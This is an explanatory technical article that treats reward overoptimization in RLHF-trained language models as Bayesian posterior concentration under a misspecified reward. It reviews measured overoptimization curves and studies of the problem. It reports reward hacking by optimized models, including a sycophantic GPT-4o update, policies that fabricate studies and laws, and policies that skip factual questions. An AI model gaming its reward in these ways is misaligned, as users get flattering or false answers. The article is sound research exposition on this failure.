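# Reward overoptimization as posterior concentration under a misspecified likelihood

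## What is reward overoptimization, and what does the Bayesian account of it claim?

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. At first the answers improve as the score rises, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

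One candidate explanation of reward overoptimization comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. A model optimized in the usual way has the same mathematical form as a revised belief. If the formula for weighing the evidence is wrong, more evidence increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from human choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and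 an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, OpenAI trained the language model on its answers to 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it sets the probability that a person prefers y at

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

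Here r is the reward. A gap of 0 between the two rewards means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people choose y 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula allows for only a certain kind of noise. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ways real preferences don't fit it: they drift, depend on framing, combine many qualities into one number, and can be circular on complex questions. Circular preferences are the clearest problem, because if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce those choices.

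### Optimizing against the reward

Here, a policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference policy, written π0, is the model before optimization. Developers use two main methods to get higher-reward answers from it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n draws n answers from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

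Either way, researchers need a measure of how far the result has moved from where it began, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)], summed over all answers y.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the optimized policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, researchers commonly use log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence.

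Reinforcement learning algorithms often maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, so a large β keeps the policy close to the initial one. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty to limit overoptimization. The inverse, λ = 1/β, is a convenient measure of optimization strength.

### Proxy and gold

The proxy reward, r̂, is the learned score that optimization increases. The gold reward, g, is the score that represents what people actually want. Experimenters can't measure g directly for real users, so they usually substitute a large reward model. They use it to label comparisons, then train smaller proxy models on those labels. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Overoptimization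 can then be plotted as r̂ rising while g falls.

The two rewards diverge for several reasons. A finite set of comparisons leaves random error in the proxy, so selecting for a high score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Optimization also moves the policy towards texts unlike any in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better, which may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Finally, the labels can fail to reflect what people intended, because labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Experiments with a gold model exclude this last source of error, because the gold model's labels define the truth.

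Overoptimization can produce obviously bad text. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community and ended up repeating phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The text received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. Deployed systems usually fail less visibly. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model endorse nearly anything, including a user's statement that they felt like a god and a prophet. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update within days.

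Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. An overoptimized model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, and the fault lies in the proxy itself. Gao and colleagues relate the two by treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Much of the Bayesian account depends on the difference between them, because it determines whether more data would help.

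### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Two answers, A and B, are enough to illustrate the three parts of Bayesian inference. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first is that the answers are equally good. The second is that A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means A wins 80% of comparisons.

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data. Say 0.9 for "equal" and 0.1 for "A is better".

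The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. If A wins all three comparisons, the likelihood is 0.5³ = 0.125 under "equal" and 0.8³ = 0.512 under "A is better".

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The products are 0.1125 for "equal" and 0.0512 for "A is better", so the posterior probabilities are 69% and 31%. The three comparisons have tripled the probability of "A is better", but "equal" is still more likely.

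If people actually choose A 70% of the time, neither hypothesis is correct and the likelihood is misspecified. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, under standard conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true process. In this example, that hypothesis is "A is better", with a divergence of 0.03 nats, against 0.08 for "equal". After 100 comparisons with 70 wins for A, its posterior probability is 96%. After 1,000 comparisons with 700 wins, the odds in its favour exceed 10²² to one, even though it is false. Jewson notes that collecting more data generally does not repair a misspecified model.

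### The claim

Maximizing average proxy reward minus a KL penalty has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_λ(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)).

The right-hand side is a prior times a factor that acts as a likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it this way, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the result a "Gibbs posterior over outputs". Doubling λ squares the evidence factor, just as observing the same data a second time would, so λ behaves like a sample size and optimizing harder is like adding evidence. If r̂ is wrong, the added evidence repeats the same error, and the posterior concentrates on the wrong outputs.

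In an invented example, the reference policy gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a thorough one 29% and a padded one 1%. The proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 2, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the proxy is wrong only on the padded answer.

| λ | Plain | Thorough | Padded | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 |
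| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.94 | 2.68 |

At first the tilt mostly moves probability from the plain answer to the thorough one, and both rewards rise. The padded answer starts out too rare to matter, but its weight grows by a factor of e^(2λ), compared with e^λ for the thorough answer, so it eventually has most of the probability.

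This account combines two separate literatures. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy as a posterior, distinguish a wrong target from a failure to reach the target, and note that a reward model is always a proxy. The results on where misspecified posteriors concentrate come from statistics and concern ordinary data. Describing overoptimization as concentration under a misspecified likelihood is an inference that joins the two. Because exp(λ r̂) is not the probability of any observed data, "misspecified" can only mean here that r̂ differs from g. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain why reward in training grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

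### Two posteriors

The word "posterior" has now done two jobs, and confusing them makes the account look either trivial or false.

The tilted policy is the posterior over outputs. The unknown is which answer to give, the prior is π0, and λ sharpens the posterior. A developer can set λ to any value without collecting more human feedback.

The posterior over reward functions is a belief about g, meaning how good each answer is, as in the example of answers A and B. Its likelihood is the Bradley-Terry formula, and it narrows as the number of comparisons, M, grows. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calculates this posterior using a bell-curve prior on each item's score, and finds more uncertainty where comparisons are sparse. The exact calculation is infeasible for language models. Yang and colleagues approximate the posterior over part of the reward model's weights,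 which gives every answer a mean score and a variance, and they subtract a penalty for the variance before choosing an answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) goes further and treats both the internal representation of a text and the final-layer weights as random.

Standard practice fits a single best reward function, r̂, to the M comparisons, discards the uncertainty around it, and gives r̂ to the optimizer as the evidence for the posterior over outputs. Nothing in this procedure makes λ depend on M. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and one could apply the same λ to all of them. With few comparisons and a large λ, the policy can put nearly all its probability on one answer even though the data leave the reward very uncertain. In that case, the problem may be too little data rather than a misspecified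 model, and the remedy would be different.

Several claims follow that measurements or proofs can check:

- As λ grows, the gold reward should rise, peak and fall. The theorems on concentration describe only the limit, however, and the hump in the table depends on the numbers chosen. Had the padded answer been worth 3 in gold reward, the curve would have climbed all the way.
- With a finite set of possible outputs, the gold curve should level off at the gold reward of whichever output has the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues instead read their fitted curves as implying an unbounded loss in the limit.
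- If a wrong likelihood is the cause, more comparisons should help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues did find less overoptimization with more data, which could mean that their proxies had not reached that point or that much of the damage was sampling error.
- Statisticians have remedies for misspecification, and these should carry over. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power, usually below one, so that the evidence counts for less. A coarsened posterior conditions on data close to what was observed and not on the exact data. For a language model the test is whether either one yields better answers by the gold reward, or merely slows the approach to the same bad ones.

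## What do measured overoptimization curves look like?

Measured curves differ mainly in how far the gold reward falls after its peak. Some policies end up with a lower gold reward than they started with, while others level off.

### The founding measurement

Until 2022 the evidence for overoptimization was mostly anecdotal, because collecting enough human labels to trace a full curve is too expensive for most researchers. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a gold model, which scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. The policy in most runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. They optimized it with best-of-n or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much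 the policy changes at each step.

They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: g(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: g(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β governs how fast further optimization erodes it. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient, which happens to share the symbol.) The values differ between the two methods and can differ from one proxy to the next. A little calculus gives the main features of each curve:

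| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at d = 0 | α | infinite |
| Position of the peak | d = α / 2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Both formulas came from trial and error rather than theory, so their success on new data matters more than their fit to the old. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the early part of each run and check the fit against the later part, which they had already seen when they chose the formula.

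The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, and the paper notes that it probably does not hold there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite but gives much worse extrapolation. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d requires a third constant, and the best fits made that power so small that the result was close to a logarithm.

### What moves the curve

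Larger proxies overoptimize less. In both formulas, β falls smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grows. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used the same α for every proxy size, so only β varied with size. This regularity let them predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but the constants did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while making one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. Aouad and colleagues have since found a simple law relating the number of comparisons to the height of the peak, though they did not fit the rest of the curve.

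Policy size made surprisingly little difference to overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues suggested a Bayesian explanation in which the initial policy is a prior, and a bigger model is just a more accurate prior that does not optimize the reward any harder. They tested only two sizes, so the finding is suggestive at best.

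PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak gold reward and to go past that peak, because the two methods search differently. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO peaks somewhat higher. KL divergence is thus useful for comparing two PPO runs, but a poor guide to whether a PPO run is more optimized than a best-of-n sample.

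### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty largely to prevent overoptimization, but when Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty sizes in 2022, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have done. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

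If this result holds, the penalty and the stopping time trace out the same curve, so the measured curves can be used in place of the Bayesian account's theoretical ones. This matters because the tilted policy is the optimum for a given penalty, whereas nearly all the PPO curves in the 2022 paper come from runs with no explicit penalty.

Later evidence is mixed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization for a single reward model but significantly reduced the final gold reward. This is expected if the penalty stopped the policy before its peak. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization even at a given KL distance, which contradicts the finding of an unchanged frontier.

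Other ways of restraining the policy do seem to shift the curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps the policy within the region where the reward model has training data, however far that region extends. The policy's gold reward kept rising at distances where every KL penalty tested had failed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and instead steered training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. GPT-judged win rates were higher than with the penalty. The gold reward at a given distance therefore depends on the direction in which the policy moves as well as on the proxy.

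### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They solve the tilted-policy formula for the reward. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal the penalty coefficient times log(π/π0), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward, and training adjusts the policy until its implied reward fits the comparisons.

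Overoptimization also occurs in direct methods, which train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven penalty coefficients each. Their gold score was the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With weak penalties, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was the least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

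Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula to these win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The data therefore support using d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the variable, but are not enough to distinguish the logarithmic formula from the quadratic in d. Neither can hold for arbitrarily large d, because a win rate cannot fall below zero.

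Larger models overoptimized less in these experiments. This may be compatible with the 2022 finding on policy size, despite the apparent conflict. In direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models reduced overoptimization in the 2022 runs.

### Does the hump appear everywhere?

Coste and colleagues reproduced the basic rise and fall with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to mimic disagreement among human annotators.

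It also appears when the gold score is not a model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-n to reasoning problems with known answers, so the gold reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. They sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with a general-purpose reward model.

| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
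|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

At n = 512 the divergence is only about 5.2 nats. The hump is therefore not an artefact of using one neural network to grade another, and it can appear at a small divergence when the reward model is poorly suited to the task.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n never does harm. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a hump, a dip followed by recovery, and immediate decline. In their experiments,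 with 12,600 sampled answers per prompt, some proxies produced a hump, and others were so poor that the best policy was the unoptimized one.

The gold reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 40th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 elsewhere. The average gold reward falls from 0.105 at n = 1 to 0.032 at n = 5, rises to 0.25 at n = 140, and then falls towards zero. The theorem holds if the average gold reward at each level of proxy reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. This assumption about the proxy is plausible for many reward models, but it doesn't always hold.

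The most detailed recent measurement found that the gold reward plateaued. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models against proxies built from the same two families, with a KL penalty of 0.005. They measured the gold reward by averaging the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models, and checked the result with independent language-model judges. The proxy reward rose throughout the 600 steps. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy, 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, yet the gold reward fell no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

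The average can stay flat while behaviour changes greatly. In the same experiments, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns on 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama proxy instead left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001 supports this explanation. Gold reward in that run fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits the early-stopping result. Gold reward may plateau in a penalized run because the policy never moves far enough past the peak for it to fall.

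### Repeating the cycle

In practice, developers often collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this from their reinforcement learning formula. Divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, and assume that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances add up. The total gold reward is then

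k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Repetition over k rounds thus adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69 βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29 βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Overoptimization shrank with each round, and the improvement levelled off after about three, which broadly agrees with the prediction. The most reliable method was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart each round from the original policy.

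The prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, policies that had overoptimized in the early rounds did not recover, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. This does not quite refute the prediction, because the formula assumes that each round stops after a short distance, whereas they trained for 6,000 steps in every round. But the result suggests that α and β are unlikely to stay constant once a round has overshot.

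### What the curves cannot show

Most of these gold scores come from a model, which can make mistakes of its own. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At n = 30,000 it selected a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. If a gold model and a proxy share a mistake, answers that exploit it count as improvements. Shared mistakes are more likely when both descend from similar pretrained models, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although their outside judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

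Between n = 1 and n = 30,000, the riddle's gold score rose from −0.52 to 0.48, fell to −0.34 and rose again to 0.55. The smooth hump is a property of averages over many prompts, so a theory about the posterior for a single prompt does not have to reproduce it.

Few experiments have measured human judgements directly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against a reward model. People judged that moderate optimization improved the summaries and that strong optimization made them worse. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives more detailed measurements, but only for very gentle optimization. It took existing sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and tilted each set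 towards items with a high proxy score. The change in human rating closely followed A√KL + B·KL, where A and B come from the ratings. With d for √KL and a negative B, this is the best-of-n formula. Its slope in d is finite at the origin, which supports the suspicion that the logarithmic formula fails there. The measurements stop at 0.10 nats, while choosing the better of two answers can produce a KL of up to 0.19 nats, so they cannot show where human ratings peak or how fast they fall afterwards.

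At the other end, computing time limits how far best-of-n curves extend. Reaching a divergence of K nats takes roughly e^(K+1) samples per prompt. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, about 8.4 nats, and report that generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At the same rate, 12 nats would take about 25,000 hours.

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy, but most PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below 150 nats, and they cut off the few that went beyond. The first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments is a rare case of a run that continued well past its peak. Beyond about 200 nats, its gold reward collapsed to below zero, so the policy had lost everything it had gained. Wolf and colleagues compared training recipes but did not test a formula for the decline. The fitted formulas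 imply that the gold reward keeps falling, but no one has measured whether it eventually levels off.

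## In what sense is an optimized policy a Bayesian posterior?

The policy that exactly maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian posterior, and the proof takes a few lines. Whether trained policies come close to that optimum is an empirical question, and the evidence suggests that policies trained with PPO are often not close to it.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Fix a prompt and let y range over the possible answers. The quantity to maximize is

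F(π) = Σ π(y) r̂(y) − (1/λ) Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)].

Multiplying by λ doesn't change which policy is best, and it lets the two sums combine into one:

λF(π) = −Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(λ r̂(y)))].

The expression π0(y) exp(λ r̂(y)) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z(λ). Dividing by Z(λ) gives the tilted policy π_λ, and the objective becomes

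λF(π) = log Z(λ) − KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_λ is the unique maximizer.

Fan reaches the same result by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper bound and that the policy uses only answers with nonzero probability under π0. An answer that π0 never produces therefore keeps zero probability however large λ becomes.

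In the earlier example of plain, thorough and padded answers, the tilted policy at λ = 2 has an objective value of 0.61. The reference policy scores 0.31, always giving the thorough answer scores 0.38, and always giving the padded answer scores −0.30, because the penalty for moving that far from the reference policy exceeds the extra reward.

At the optimum, the adjusted reward r̂(y) − (1/λ) log [π(y)/π0(y)] is the same for every answer (0.61 in the example). If it were higher for one answer, shifting probability towards that answer would improve the objective. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this condition to test a trained policy by measuring how uneven the adjusted rewards are across sampled answers. When the samples come from the policy itself, this measure equals how far the policy's objective value falls below the best possible value.

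### Training as variational inference

Nobody can calculate π_λ directly for a language model, because Z(λ) is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be calculated. It searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The last equation shows that KL-penalized reinforcement learning does the same thing, because adjusting the model's weights to raise F lowers KL(π‖π_λ) by a proportional amount.

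Korbak and colleagues also describe an event that the posterior conditions on. They assume that the reward is never positive. Any reward with an upper bound can be made to satisfy this by subtracting a constant, which leaves the tilted policy unchanged. They then define a binary "optimality" variable that equals 1 with probability exp(r̂(y)) when the answer is y. If π0 is the prior, then by Bayes' rule the distribution of answers given that the variable equals 1 is the tilted policy at λ = 1. The KL-penalized objective is the evidence lower bound, a lower bound on the log probability that the variable equals 1.

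A sampling procedure illustrates this and extends it to any whole number λ. The procedure draws an answer from π0 and keeps it only if it passes λ independent tests. The answer passes each test with probability exp(r̂(y) − r̂max), where r̂max is the highest proxy reward. In the example, a plain answer passes each test 14% of the time, a thorough one 37% of the time and a padded one always. With two tests, 10,000 drafts from π0 leave about 128 plain answers, 392 thorough ones and 100 padded ones, which are the proportions of the tilted policy at λ = 2. Each unit of λ therefore acts like one more observation that the answer passed, although nobody has observed anything new about the answer's quality.

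Fan calls the tilted policy a Gibbs posterior, a term that statisticians use more narrowly. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) explains that a Gibbs posterior links data to an unknown quantity through a loss function instead of a likelihood. The statistician then doesn't need a model of how the data arose. The loss there is an average over data. In the tilted policy, the loss of an answer y is −r̂(y), and the human comparisons matter only through their earlier effect on r̂. Fan accordingly describes exp(λ r̂) as a "pseudo-likelihood".

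Fan's account also reverses the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues minimize KL(π‖π_λ), as reinforcement learning does, while Fan minimizes KL(π_λ‖π), which amounts to fine-tuning on samples from π0 weighted by exp(λ r̂). Both lead to π_λ if the model can represent it. If it can't, Fan's objective heavily penalizes a policy for leaving out answers that π_λ gives, whereas the reinforcement learning objective penalizes it for giving answers that π_λ almost never gives. Reinforcement learning can therefore settle on a narrow subset of the posterior's answers.

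### The dictionary

For n independent observations, the likelihood of a parameter θ is exp(n · ℓ(θ)), where ℓ(θ) is the average log-likelihood per observation. Matching this with exp(λ r̂(y)) gives the following correspondence.

| Bayesian inference | Optimized language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter θ | Answer y | No answer is the "true" one that generated data |
| Prior | Reference policy π0 | π0 describes which texts are likely, not which are good |
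| Sample size n | Inverse temperature λ | The developer chooses λ |
| Average log-likelihood ℓ | Proxy reward r̂ | ℓ changes as data arrive, while r̂ stays fixed |
| Marginal likelihood of the data | Normalizing sum Z(λ) | Z(λ) is not the probability of any data |
| Pseudo-true parameter | Answer with the highest proxy reward | The answer is best by r̂, not closest to a true distribution |
| Variational approximation | Trained policy | Training may stop far from the best approximation |

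The rows for sample size and the pseudo-true parameter are inferences from the shared formula, unlike the match between prior and reference policy. As n grows, ℓ approaches its expected value. The pseudo-true parameter maximizes that expected value, so it corresponds to the answer with the highest r̂.

The formula also shows how fast the tilted policy approaches that answer. If y* has the highest proxy reward, then

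π_λ(y) / π_λ(y*) = [π0(y) / π0(y*)] · exp(−λ(r̂(y*) − r̂(y))).

The reference policy gives the thorough answer 29 times as often as the padded one, but the padded answer's proxy reward is higher by 1. The padded answer becomes the more likely of the two when λ exceeds log 29, or about 3.4. This threshold would be higher if the padded answer were rarer under the reference policy or the reward gap were smaller.

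The distributions π_λ form an exponential family, so the standard identities for such families hold for any r̂. Khalaf and colleagues give two of them. The mean proxy reward is the derivative of log Z(λ), and the KL divergence from π0 is λ times that mean, minus log Z(λ). Differentiating log Z(λ) a second time shows that the mean proxy reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of r̂ under π_λ. A variance can't be negative, so the mean proxy reward never falls as λ increases, but there is no such guarantee for the gold reward.

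The value of λ means little without the scale of r̂, because doubling every reward and halving λ gives the same policy. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula has a natural scale: a reward gap of 1 means that one answer is expected to win against the other e times as often as it loses. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds between two answers by this predicted ratio of wins to losses. At λ = 4, it multiplies them by the ratio's fourth power, as if four comparisons had all gone the same way, though these comparisons are the reward model's predictions and not human judgments.

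### Best-of-n as a tilt

Best-of-n has no λ and no explicit penalty, but it also produces an exponential tilt. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy reward, defined as the share of π0's answers that score no higher. If ties are negligible, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The highest of n ranks falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The selected rank therefore has density

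n u^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) log u).

The density n uⁿ⁻¹ on [0, 1] is a uniform prior tilted by log u with strength n − 1. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the KL divergence from the prior is log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for best-of-n sampling.

The formula is only an upper bound because of its assumption about ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. As n increases, the better output becomes nearly certain and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also proves that if no output has probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long texts usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula is often accurate for them, but it can fail on prompts with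 a few short, common answers.

Best-of-n matches the tilted policy exactly only if the proxy reward equals log u up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove this condition for continuous rewards in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. They also prove that the divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero as outputs get longer. That theorem requires n to grow exponentially with length, each token to depend only on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward to be a sum of local terms. A reward model that scores an answer as a whole doesn't satisfy the last condition. Even when the theorem applies, a small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long text.

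Best-of-n sampling and the tilted policy often give similar results. In the three-answer example, best-of-100 picks the padded answer 63% of the time and the thorough one 37%, compared with 64% and 34% for the tilted policy at λ = 4. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law for the gold reward held under both methods. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to sample from a distribution very close to π_λ without training, by drawing n answers and choosing one at random with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. For a fixed temperature, the divergence from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

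### Is the reward really evidence?

The optimality variable is a mathematical device, and raising λ adds no data, so the posterior's probabilities don't have their usual meaning. If the tilted policy gives the padded answer 64% of the time, that doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that the padded answer is best. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) warns in its abstract that an arbitrarily defined posterior can't be expected to measure uncertainty meaningfully.

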